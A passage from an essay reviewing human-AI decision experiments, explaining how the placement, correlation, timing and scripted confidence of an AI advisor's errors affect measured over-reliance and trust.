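| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |

The advisor makes 20 errors in each column. The unaided person is right on 16 of them (80%) when her errors are independent of the advisor's, but on only 8 (40%) when the correlation is 0.5. Disagreements between the two fall from 32 cases to 16.

Suppose she now sees the advice, never changes an answer that the advisor confirms, and gives up a right answer in a quarter of the cases where wrong advice contradicts it. With independent errors, she ends up wrong on 8 of the advisor's 20 errors (the 4 she got wrong herself and a quarter of the other 16), so her over-reliance score is 40%. With a correlation of 0.5, she ends up wrong on 14 of the 20 and scores 70%, although she treats advice in the same way. Placing the advisor's errors at random gives a correlation of zero on average. If a real system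 tends to fail on the same cases as people, an experiment with randomly placed errors will make over-reliance look rarer than it would be with that system.

In the correlated case, she would have given 12 of those 14 wrong answers without the advice, so the advice caused only two errors, compared with four when the errors were independent. Over-reliance is therefore higher in the correlated case even though the advice does less harm. The 70% is the relevant figure for a hospital that wants to know how often its doctors will catch the AI's mistakes. To learn how much harm the wrong advice does, researchers have to compare the answers people give after receiving it with the answers unaided people would have given.

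Scores that count only right first answers avoid the problem only if she defends a right answer as firmly on hard cases as on easy ones. Both columns assume this, since she keeps 75% of her right first answers in each, but it is doubtful. In the first puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, people gave up an answer far more often when they had little confidence in it. If she kept only 50% of her right first answers on the correlated errors, her over-reliance would reach 80%. Such scores also rest on fewer trials. With five error trials each, about 8% of participants would have no right first answer to defend if errors correlate at 0.5, compared with fewer than one in a thousand if they are independent.

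Correlation between their errors also limits how accurate a person and an advisor can be together. A person who always knew whom to believe when she and the advisor disagreed would be wrong only when both were wrong. She would be right 96% of the time if their errors were independent and 88% of the time if the correlation were 0.5. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes a related result for statistical combinations of predictions. A person paired with an AI can outperform two people or two AIs if the gap in accuracy between the person and the AI is not too wide, and a lower correlation allows a wider gap.

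Steyvers and Kumar add in the same article that people who get no feedback can judge an AI by the cases on which they feel confident. In the crudest version, a person counts how often the advisor agrees with her, which would be 68% of the time in the independent column and 84% in the correlated one. She will then overestimate the accuracy of an advisor that shares her mistakes and rate it above an equally accurate one that makes different mistakes.

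### Advice that always opposes the participant

Error correlation can also be negative. It is −0.25 if the participant and the advisor are each 80% accurate and never err on the same case. It is −1 if the advisor always contradicts the participant on two-option questions. The advisor is then right exactly when the participant is wrong, so its accuracy is one minus the participant's.

In the population quiz in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, 462 working adults chose between two countries, and the AI always recommended the one they had not chosen. Participants' first choices were right in 1,777 of 2,772 cases (64.1%), so the AI was right in the other 995 (35.9%). Half of the participants got plain recommendations, and the others got a warmer version that acknowledged their reasoning before recommending the opposite. When the advice was wrong, participants switched to it 24.2% of the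 time with the plain wording and 32.3% with the warm wording. When it was right, they switched 26.3% of the time with the plain wording and 39.4% with the warm wording.

The rule is efficient because it gave the researchers six disagreements from six questions. With a person and an advisor who are each 80% accurate and err independently, they would need about 19 questions to get that many. The comparison between the two wordings is also sound, because the researchers assigned the wording at random, and one wording made people switch more often than the other whether the advice was right or wrong.

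The switching rates are harder to interpret. Participants who assumed the AI was an ordinary one, with 80% accuracy and errors independent of their own, would have expected it to be right in 69% of their disagreements. It was right barely half as often. If both groups began at the overall accuracy of 64.1%, following the advice as often as they did lowered their accuracy to about 58%. This drop does not necessarily show poor judgment, because the experiment targeted the AI's errors at participants' correct answers, and an ordinary AI's errors are not targeted in this way.

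The rule would also distort any comparison between skilled and unskilled participants. Someone who is right 80% of the time does best by never switching to the advisor's answer, while always switching is best for someone who is right 40% of the time. If skilled participants switched less often, researchers couldn't tell whether this was because of their skill or because they had sensed that their advisor was bad.

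An experiment can't properly randomize the advice if the advisor must always disagree with the participant. With two options, such an advisor is right exactly when the participant is wrong. More options help only a little, because the advisor can then respond to a wrong answer with either the right one or another wrong one, but it must still be wrong whenever the participant is right.

### Equally accurate advisors with different mistakes

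*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether it matters where the advisor's errors fall. It used single sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a jacket or a laptop. First, 54 crowd workers sorted 129 sentences by product, with at least ten answers for each sentence. A sentence counted as easy if everyone gave the right label, difficult if about 70–80% did, and impossible if 40–60% did. For example, "It needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too" was easy, and "I am going to buy a new cheap one" was impossible.

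The researchers then wrote the output of three classifiers for the same 30 sentences, ten of each kind. Each classifier mislabeled eight sentences, which made it 73% accurate, and made all its mistakes on one kind. Papenmeier and colleagues decided against training a model because a real one would probably have erred on all three kinds. They showed each classifier's labels to 45 participants, who judged whether each label was correct. The participants got no feedback and didn't know who or what had produced the labels. At the end, they estimated how many labels had been right.

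| | Errors on easy sentences | Errors on difficult sentences | Errors on impossible sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate error correlation | −0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Unaided people who chose the wrong label | 0% | 20–30% | 40–60% |
| Participants who accepted a wrong label (estimate) | 1% | 50% | 64% |
| Accuracy that participants perceived | 66% | 73% | 78% |

The correlations follow from the formula above if unaided people err on 0%, 25% and 50% of the three kinds of sentence, respectively. The figures in the third row are estimates, because the published agreement rates (21%, 58% and 67%) include the two correct labels in each set of ten. The estimates assume that participants accepted those two as often as the other groups accepted correct labels on the same kind of sentence.

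With the accuracy fixed at 73%, a researcher could thus have reported either almost no over-reliance or a majority following wrong advice. Much of the 64% is shared error, since about half of unaided people would have chosen the same wrong label. On the difficult sentences, the labels seem to have added 20 to 30 percentage points. Several participants said they followed the label when in doubt, which is hardly a fault on a sentence whose correct label nobody could have known.

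Perceived accuracy rises across the table, as one would expect if people judge a classifier partly by how often they agree with it. But agreement doesn't fully explain their estimates. Two other groups saw classifiers that made no mistakes. Participants estimated the accuracy at 95% when all 30 sentences were easy and at 82% for the mixed set, although they had accepted 89% of the labels on the mixed set. They apparently remembered some labels they had accepted despite doubts. The 95% may be a little low, since two attention checks that looked like ordinary questions required the answer "no".

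### What people infer from an easy mistake

Papenmeier and colleagues left participants to find the errors themselves, so mistakes on hard sentences may have done less harm simply because people missed them. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) told people whether the AI had failed and asked what they concluded.

Their theory starts from the way people judge one another. Suppose a strong student fails an easy question 2% of the time and a hard one 40% of the time, while a weak student fails them 20% and 70% of the time. The weak student is ten times as likely to fail the easy question but only 1.75 times as likely to fail the hard one. A teacher who began with no idea which student she had would be 91% sure it was the weak one after an easy failure, and 64% sure after a hard failure. This is good reasoning about people. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that we carry it over to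 machines by treating a task's difficulty for an AI as a mixture:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI.

A person with λ = 0 correctly judges which tasks are hard for the AI, while a person with λ = 1 assumes that the tasks that are hard for people are also the ones that are hard for the AI.

To test this, they needed a system for which the assumption is false. They gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice questions from an international mathematics test for schools. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty for humans. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder ones. For each rise of ten percentage points in the share of people who failed a question, they lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of success by about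 3 points and of a person's chance by 6.5 points. Learning that ChatGPT had failed another question lowered their estimates more if that question was easy for humans.

Dreyfuss and Raux found the same tendency with a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed parents real conversations in which the chatbot's answer was useless, chosen in pairs so that one answer was a more understandable mistake than the other. If someone asked which car seat to buy, for example, the more understandable answer might explain where in the car to install one, and the stranger answer might discuss the best baby food. Parents who saw the stranger failures lost more trust in the chatbot. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen the understandable failures. The chatbot answered most questions well, so its strange mistakes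 did not reflect its overall quality.

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that when an AI that looks for people near railway tracks missed someone barely visible, participants' ratings of it fell by about 30 points. Missing someone easy to see lowered the ratings by about 12 points more. Participants reacted mainly to the failure itself, and less to how easy the task had been.

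### The diagram experiment

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to discourage people from using a generative tool more than errors on hard tasks would. They tested 577 American adults with a tool that turned written instructions into diagrams. Participants first watched it attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. The researchers induced one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Before seeing each result, participants predicted whether the tool would succeed, and they earned ten cents for each correct prediction. At the end, they saw a summary that included the error rate.

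They then saw new diagrams and bid for the right to use the tool. If they used it and it produced the diagram they wanted, they earned 50 cents. After each bid, the computer drew a random price. Participants who bid at least that much paid the price, not their bid, and used the tool. Their best strategy was to bid what they thought the tool was worth, because a lower bid could lose them a good deal and a higher bid could make them overpay.

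Mean bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. They differed little between errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and errors on hard ones (25 cents, p = 0.161). This result is consistent with no effect, or with one about as large as that of two additional errors. The difference between easy and hard diagrams didn't grow with the number of errors.

The error rate had a modest effect too. A risk-neutral person who expected the tool's record to continue would have bid up to 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a difference of 20 cents. The actual bids differed by 6 cents. But participants had to write the instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's.

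This null result conflicts less with the earlier studies than it seems to. Anthis and colleagues showed every failure, so participants couldn't overlook errors on hard cases, as people could with the jacket and laptop sentences. That left only the inference from easy failures, which Dreyfuss and Raux had measured in people's beliefs. Beliefs also differed in the diagram experiment, where participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams rated AI as less useful to them on a questionnaire than those who had seen errors on hard ones (p = 0.036). There was no clear effect on what they would pay.

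Averaging the bids may also have hidden a reaction. Someone who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams and succeed on complex ones could sensibly bid less for the simple ones and more for the complex. Her average might then stay the same even though she had learned the pattern. Comparing bids by type of diagram would better test whether people used what they had seen.

Anthis and colleagues offer an explanation based on two properties of an error pattern: alignment, or how well it fits what people expected, and clarity, or how sure people are of where the tool fails. People know what a calculator can do and rely on it without hesitation, even though it is nothing like a person. In the diagram experiment, errors on easy tasks were poorly aligned with expectations but about as clear as errors on hard tasks, particularly because the diagrams came in order of difficulty. The researchers propose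 repeating the experiment with errors that have a less visible cause, such as an unusual character in a label, or that follow no pattern at all.

Familiarity with AI may also affect how people react to errors on easy cases. In an exploratory analysis, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones. Those who followed the subject more closely showed no such difference. If more people have since learned that AI can fail at easy tasks, experiments from a few years ago may overstate how much such failures put people off today.

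### Errors that follow a rule

Participants can learn from systematic errors, and what they learn may be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2023) designed the three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* around a single consistent error, using a tissue-sample task that they later reused to test warnings. Participants compared two cell colors in samples of 2,500 cells, split 80/20, 70/30 or 60/40 in either direction. The simulated AI mislabeled all ten samples with a 40/60 split and labeled the other 50 correctly, including the mirror-image samples at 60/40.

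The task was easy enough for people to catch the AI's error. In the first experiment, students working alone misjudged 0.69 of the ten critical samples on average, and those with the AI misjudged 2.21. The advice therefore accounted for about 1.5 of the 2.2 errors, or 69%.

In the second experiment, 199 people recruited online judged the 60 samples either with the AI or alone, then continued without it. Those who had the AI misjudged 35% of the critical samples, compared with 6% for those who worked alone. After the advice stopped, they still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% for the others. Both groups also saw five new samples with equal numbers of both colors, so neither label was correct. Those who had worked with the AI chose the label that matched its bias for an average of 2.91 of the five, compared with 2.15 for the others. They had apparently extended the AI's rule to cases it had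 never advised them on.

In the third experiment, all participants worked both with and without the AI. Those who began with it misjudged 37% of the critical samples while they had its advice, and still misjudged 33% afterwards without it. Those who began alone misjudged 7%, and then 37% with the advice, so practice did not protect them. About 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the advice.

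Vicente and Matute suggest that people either learned a new criterion from the AI or were slow to take back control of a task they had stopped attending to. The results for samples with equal numbers of both colors support the first explanation, since inattention alone should produce errors in both directions. But no group saw an AI that made ten errors scattered over all kinds of sample, so it is unclear how much of the over-reliance during the assisted phase depended on the errors being systematic. The later bias almost certainly did depend on this, because scattered errors leave no rule to carry over, so an experiment with randomly placed errors could not have found it.

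Systematic errors can also help people, if they learn where not to trust the advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. The study varied the boundary's parsimony (how simple it is to describe) and stochasticity (how erratically the AI errs within it), as well as the task's dimensionality (how many features a person has to keep track of). For example, an advisor that is wrong on every review under 50 words has a simpler and more regular boundary than one that is wrong on half of the short reviews that mention breakfast. People found it easier to work out when to trust the AI if its boundary was simple and regular.

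Knowing where an advisor errs can greatly improve a person's accuracy. Suppose an advisor is 80% accurate and all its errors lie in a recognizable fifth of the cases, where it is always wrong. A person who decides those cases herself with 80% accuracy and follows the advisor on the rest will be right 96% of the time. If the same number of errors is spread over two fifths of the cases, so that the advisor is right half the time there, the best she can do by this method is 92%. If the errors are entirely random, she has no region to avoid and must judge each piece of advice on its merits, however long she works with the system.

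The boundary between the cases Vicente and Matute's AI got right and those it got wrong was about as simple and regular as possible, but many participants still followed its wrong advice. A simple boundary evidently isn't enough to prevent this. The AI was wrong on the samples nearest to an even split, and its colored label was easier to take in than thousands of cells, so people who had stopped looking closely had little chance of finding the boundary.

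### Error patterns of genuine models

The realistic placement of errors depends on the system an experiment is meant to represent. The skin-disease network used by Groh and colleagues did best on classic presentations, which doctors also found easiest, so the network and the doctors tended to err on the same cases. For such a system, placing errors at random understates how often users will fail to catch wrong advice. ChatGPT 3.5's errors on the mathematics questions had no such link with human difficulty. An average test-taker would have correctly answered roughly two thirds of the questions it got wrong, about the same share as for other questions, so random placement would have imitated it well.

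Researchers use the term "jagged frontier" for the way language models can fail at things people find easy while doing well at things people find hard. Anthis and colleagues note that models can speak dozens of languages yet fail to count the letters in a word or answer a reworded riddle. Dreyfuss and Raux stress that their figures come from an old model and that the frontier moves quickly. Models have improved so much since 2023 that they no longer make many of the simple mistakes, so a correlation measured then is no basis for a script meant to represent a current model.

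Genuine errors may also be harder to foresee than the ones researchers write. In *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), 119 students played a video game in which they landed a spaceship between two flags. They then watched the first half to three quarters of recorded landings, some by a person and some by a trained neural network, and guessed whether each would succeed. The researchers had arranged for people and the network to perform equally well, but the two flew differently. People steadied the ship above the landing pad and then descended, while the network came down outside the flags and slid the ship along the ground between them.

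When the students knew whether a person or the network was flying, they correctly predicted 69.8% of the person's successful landings and 65.9% of the failed ones, compared with 61.6% and 54.2% for the network. The gap was similar when they didn't know, so it came from the flying and not from the label "AI". The students also didn't realize they were worse at predicting the network. Each had played 30 rounds beforehand, which had taught them how people fail at the game but not how the network does. The study covered only one game and one network, and the students were predicting outcomes, not weighing advice. Still, a script contains mistakes that a person thought up, usually so that participants could recognize them, and it probably leaves out failures as strange as the network's.

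People's expectations make an AI's strange failures harder to handle. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Participants in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) overestimated how closely a language model's choices matched human ones. Dreyfuss and Raux ran an experiment with an AI that was right on 66% of both easy and hard questions. People were right on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard questions. After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of participants used the AI for every question when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. Giving a scripted advisor a friendly name may therefore change how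 participants interpret its mistakes.

Few experiments compare error patterns directly, as *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) also notes. Most could at least reveal their own pattern by reporting how often unaided people are right on the trials where the advisor is wrong. This requires a pilot study in which people answer all the cases alone. Papenmeier and colleagues' pilot took each worker about ten minutes and cost about £65 in payments. Ten answers per case give only a rough ranking of the cases by difficulty, since a sentence that 75% of people label correctly will get ten correct answers out of ten about 6% of the time. The average over all the error trials is less noisy, and it determines how much of the measured over-reliance would have occurred without any advice.

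Researchers who know how often unaided people get each case right can also match a script to a real system. If unaided people are right on 40% of the cases a hospital's software gets wrong, researchers can put the scripted errors on cases where unaided accuracy also averages 40%. This reproduces the software's overlap with human error but not the content of its mistakes. Someone must also have run the software on cases with known answers, and researchers with access to those outputs could replay them instead of using a script.

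## When in the session the errors come

After choosing which cases carry wrong advice, researchers still have to order the cases. If two participants each see 20 cases with an 80% accurate advisor, one might see all four errors in the first six cases and the other in the last six. The first participant has good reason to distrust the advisor early on, while the second has almost none until the last six cases.

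Experimenters mostly use one of four ordering rules:

- Free random order: a computer shuffles all the cases separately for each participant.
- Fixed quotas: every block of trials contains the same number of errors, shuffled within the block.
- Errors held back: the advisor starts out accurate, so that participants come to rely on it before it fails.
- Errors first: the advisor starts badly, so that researchers can see whether trust recovers.

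Free random order spreads errors evenly across the session on average, but participants' early trials can differ a lot. With five errors in 20 trials, about 60% of participants see an error in the first three trials. If early errors have lasting effects, this makes individual scores noisier, although it doesn't bias a comparison between randomly assigned groups. Showing everyone the same shuffled order removes this noise but makes the results depend on that order.

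### Two errors in every eight trials

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, set a quota of errors for each part of the session. Fifty-six people with clinical training, from medical students to attending physicians, judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed pleural effusion, a buildup of fluid around the lungs. A scripted advisor was right on 18 and wrong on six, with two errors in each of three eight-trial blocks. The researchers spread the errors evenly to make participants less likely to infer a simple pattern, and told them nothing about the advisor's accuracy.

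But a quota is itself a pattern. If a participant has completed n trials of a block and e of them carried wrong advice, the chance that the next recommendation is wrong is

(2 − e) / (8 − n).

The chance that the next recommendation is wrong is 25% at the start of a block and 50% after four correct recommendations in a row. It is zero after two errors, so a participant who has noticed both could infer that the rest of the block is correct. The second error comes on the sixth trial on average, which leaves two trials per block, or six in the session, on which the advice is certain to be right. The last recommendation is wrong in one block out of four, and a participant who had kept count could be sure of that too.

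Participants can infer much less if the same six errors are shuffled freely across the session. On average, only 2.6 trials follow the last error, and participants could know that the advice on those trials is correct only if they knew that the total was six. However, only 16% of shuffles put exactly two errors in each block, and 18% leave at least one block with none.

The quota probably did little harm in this experiment. To exploit it, participants would have had to notice where each block began, catch both errors and work out the rule from at most two earlier blocks. They rejected only a little over half of the wrong recommendations, so most would have lost count. The risk is greater in experiments that give feedback after every trial or have many more blocks. Researchers could reduce it by putting one, two and three errors in the three blocks, in random order, which keeps the total at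 six.

Han and colleagues were mainly interested in a "verifiable explanation", a card that half of the participants could open. It showed which part of the X-ray to inspect and what signs to look for, but gave no diagnosis. When the advice was wrong, these participants moved their gaze between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for the others, and looked at the X-ray for longer (5.1 seconds against 4.3). They rejected the wrong advice in 56.5% of cases, compared with 51.2% without the card. Han and colleagues don't treat this difference as evidence of better diagnosis, so it is unclear whether the extra checking helped.

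The gaze data could also show whether any participants had discovered the quota, since those who had would probably spend less time on the X-rays after the second error in a block.

### An advisor that declines and recovers

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, divided the session into pre-error, error and post-error phases. Their 131 participants sorted 216 images into two categories, first without advice and then, in a later session, with a simulated AI. Some sorted geometric forms by rules they had to learn from examples, and others sorted pictures into real photographs and AI-generated fakes.

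The advised session had nine blocks of 24 trials. Each recommendation had a 90% chance of being right in the first three blocks, then 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and 90% again in the last three. The computer drew each recommendation independently, so there was no fixed number of errors for participants to work out, but the number varied from person to person. On average, there were about seven errors before the decline, 29 during it and seven after it. Because two thirds of the wrong advice came during the decline, an over-reliance score for the whole session mostly reflects how people treat an advisor that is getting worse.

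Before the advised session, one group read that the AI was very good at the task but could make some errors. The other group read a distrust instruction, which added that people can often sense such errors and should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

Peters and Scharlau analyzed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two categories apart from any general preference for one answer. The measure of how well they tell them apart is

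d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who calls 84% of the fakes fake, and also 16% of the real photographs, has a d′ of about 2. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0.

Average d′ rose from 0.95 without advice to 1.83 with it. The improvement was 0.89 with the neutral instruction and 0.85 with the distrust instruction. The uncertainty intervals for these improvements overlap, and the groups accepted almost the same share of advice (78% and 77%), although Peters and Scharlau conclude in their abstract that the distrust instruction made performance worse. The distrust group gained slightly less from correct advice, which was the clearest difference between the groups. One warning before 216 trials seems to have had very little effect. Peters and Scharlau cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer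 that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance.

In both groups, d′ was about 2.0 before the decline, 1.3 to 1.4 during it and 2.0 afterwards. The researchers had expected people to do better after the decline than before it, because they would have learned to look out for mistakes, but they didn't.

The dip during the error phase could have occurred without any change in how people used the advice. Over the whole session, they accepted 86% of correct recommendations and 45% of wrong ones. Someone who kept to those rates would be right 82% of the time with a 90% accurate advisor and 73% of the time with a 60% accurate one, the average accuracy in the error phase. For a person with no preference for either answer, that corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9 and 1.2, a drop close to the one observed. Acceptance rates for each phase, split by whether the advice was right, would show whether people's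 use of the advice changed.

People did notice the decline, though. Their self-reported trust hadn't clearly changed after the block with 75% accuracy, but it had fallen by the end of the block with 45% accuracy, and it didn't clearly recover when the advisor's accuracy did. Peters and Scharlau suggest that the occasional errors in the opening phase may have softened the effect of the later ones. An advisor that made no errors there would better test how people respond to unexpected errors.

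### The same errors, early or late

Other experimenters have kept the errors the same and changed when they occur in the session. Some of the earliest work was on robots. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) gave participants demanding robot-handling tasks in which the robot became unreliable at different points. The drops in reliability affected participants' trust, as well as how often and when they switched the robot's autonomy mode.

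Early errors in algorithmic advice seem to reduce reliance more than late ones. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. Self-reported trust fell after both early and late errors and quickly recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. The two experiments in *When Algorithms Err* (2023) also found a larger drop in reliance after an early error, but that drop persisted, while the drop after a late error was temporary. The error's timing made no difference when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions.

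*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. The researchers showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified as harmful or harmless, for either military security or social media moderation. The AI misclassified the first image, the last, a random one or none, and the error was either mild or severe. Trust was lowest when a severe error came last (2.72 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last). Averaged over mild and severe errors, trust was similar whether the error came first (3.11) or last (3.01). All the significant contrasts were in the military setting. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no error, the evidence that the effect of timing depended on severity was weaker (p = 0.08).

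The conflict may come from when the researchers measured trust. Freel and colleagues asked about it once, after the last image. Participants who saw an error on the first image had since seen 13 correct classifications, while those who saw one on the last image had seen none. Kahr and colleagues found that trust drops after an error and then recovers, whether the error comes early or late, so a single measurement at the end would probably make late errors look worse. A fairer test would measure reliance the same number of trials after each error, so the session would have to continue after the late one.

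Average trust over a session can depend on when the errors come. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods with labels from a simulated classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong, and participants saw either all the right ones or all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust after every five images. The order made no detectable difference to the trust of novices, who mostly couldn't recognize the errors. Participants who had studied entomology reported much higher average trust if the correct labels came first.

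That difference could arise without a lasting first impression. If an entomologist reported the share of labels that had been right so far, her eight ratings would average 80% if the correct labels came first and 17% if they came last, although both orders end at 47.5%. Better evidence of a lasting first impression is that the experienced participants' estimates of the classifier's accuracy still differed by order at the end of the session, when everyone had seen the same 40 labels. Of the 27 who saw the errors first, only eight said their trust had risen as the labels improved, and one called the early misidentifications "too scandalous". But a system that makes 21 mistakes in a row is an extreme case, and these participants were rating labels, not deciding whether to follow advice.

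The effect can last for days. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) had 201 people search for housing in three sessions, two days apart. Each session had two tasks, and in each task participants had to find the one house out of 12 that met a list of requirements. They could ask a system for suggestions, which were either all correct or all incorrect within a session. The researchers used all eight possible sequences of accurate and inaccurate sessions.

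Among people who had one accurate session, average trust was higher when that session came first than when it came last (p = 0.013). Among those who had two accurate sessions, the order made no significant difference. Trust recovered when an inaccurate first session was followed by two accurate ones. These averages have the same weakness as the entomologists' ratings, because an accurate first session can raise all three measurements, while an accurate last session can raise only one.

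The researchers' behavioral data include four groups whose AI advisor was accurate in the third session. People in these groups who asked for a suggestion submitted it about 85% of the time if the advisor had been accurate in the first session and 66% of the time if it hadn't. The advisor's accuracy in the second session made almost no difference (75% if accurate, 76% if not). This suggests that the first session mattered more than the second, more recent one, though each group had only about 25 people and not all of them asked for help.

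### A short session and weeks of use

A session of 10 to 60 trials can be very short. In the X-ray experiment, participants took roughly seven or eight seconds to decide on a case with wrong advice, so the 24 decisions took about three minutes. By contrast, a radiologist who works with an AI for a month forms habits and learns from later test results and colleagues which recommendations were wrong. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022), in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, note that most earlier studies of algorithm use were cross-sectional, meaning they measured use at a single time.

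*Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) found that trust on earlier trials in a session was related to both trust and reliance on later ones, and a replication gave similar results. Participants' first guesses about an advisor therefore affect an average over 20 trials more than an average over 2,000.

*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 dissertation, covers a wider range of durations, from single-session experiments to a delivery-planning task in four sessions over two weeks and interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. People became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system, though this tolerance wasn't always appropriate. If this holds generally, short experiments overstate how much an isolated error discourages established users,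 who may also accept the next error more readily than those experiments indicate.

Short experiments may also understate the damage from a bad start, because most of them show the advice on every trial, so participants who have lost faith in the advisor still see it improve. A doctor who loses faith in optional software can stop opening it. In the housing experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues, where people had to ask for suggestions, participants who received only wrong suggestions asked for them on about half of the tasks in the first session and less than a third in the last. However, about a fifth of the people who began the experiment didn't complete all three sessions, and researchers can't tell how they would have used the system.

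Short sessions are therefore best suited to studying first use, such as how a new employee will treat a tool on the first morning. They are a poor guide to how the same person will treat it after a month, particularly if its errors are rare.

Real systems also change over weeks of use. An update can fix the mistakes a user has learned to expect and introduce others, even if overall accuracy stays the same or improves. After such an update, a participant who had learned that the advisor fails on short hotel reviews would overrule correct advice on those and accept wrong advice elsewhere. The experiments with declining and recovering advisors change how often the advisor is wrong and don't present the change as an update, so they imitate only part of this. With a script, researchers could keep the accuracy at 80%, move the errors from short reviews to long ones halfway through, and tell only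 half of the participants that the system had changed.

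## Scripted confidence scores and explanations

Many scripted advisors show a confidence score or an explanation with each recommendation. Researchers write these too, and either can help participants catch wrong advice on cases they couldn't judge for themselves. The amount of over-reliance researchers measure therefore depends partly on how much help they put into the script.

### Calibration and discrimination

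Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the advisor is right at each score, so that 80% of the recommendations shown with 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is the degree to which scores are higher on correct advice than on wrong advice. Scores can have either property without the other. For example, in a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

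Suppose a participant answers 40 two-option questions with an advisor that is right on 30 of them. Her own answers are right 70% of the time at every confidence level the advisor shows, and her errors are independent of the advisor's. Two scripts with the same advisor accuracy can both be calibrated. One shows 75% confidence on every question. The other shows 95% on 20 questions, of which the advisor gets 19 right, and 55% on the remaining 20, of which it gets 11 right.

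With the constant score, she cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, so she does best by following them all and gets 30 questions right. With the informative score, she can follow the advisor when it shows 95% and answer for herself when it shows 55%, which gets her 19 + 14 = 33 right on average. Her over-reliance score falls from 100% to 37%, although she is no better at judging the questions.

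| Scores shown | Calibrated? | Correct answers out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% on every question | Yes | 30 |
| 95% on half, 55% on half | Yes | 33 |
| 99% on half, 80% on half | No | 33 if she learns what the scores mean, 30 if she takes them at face value |

The last script in the table relabels the informative scores so that they are too high. The new scores separate correct advice from incorrect advice just as well, but a participant who believes the 80% will follow the advisor on questions where she would do better alone.

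*Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* reports a similar comparison with 130 people who monitored a model as it sorted images. One group's model was highly confident whether it was right or wrong, and the other's confidence tracked its accuracy more closely. The second group performed better. The first model's confidence was both too high and a poor guide to when it was right, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two flaws. In *Are you sure about that?* (Capiola, Harris and colleagues, 2025), each participant used several image-classification models. In most comparisons, people trusted models with high confidence and low accuracy less, and they performed worse and decided more slowly with them.

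### Learning what a score means

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to interpret distorted confidence scores. In each of 50 trials, the 200 participants watched colored dots move for one second, saw which color the AI had picked as more numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. They learned the answer immediately and earned one cent for each correct judgment. The two colors had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful information.

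The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence scores differed between groups. The typical scores below are medians calculated from the distributions the researchers used.

| Script | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
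| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

The confidence scores in all four scripts distinguish correct from incorrect advice equally well, and someone who knew the rule could have judged 97% of the trials correctly. Participants learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence about as well as they learned the standard scores. The reversed scores were much harder to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of that group still judged no more than 60% of the trials correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

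Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation for log odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

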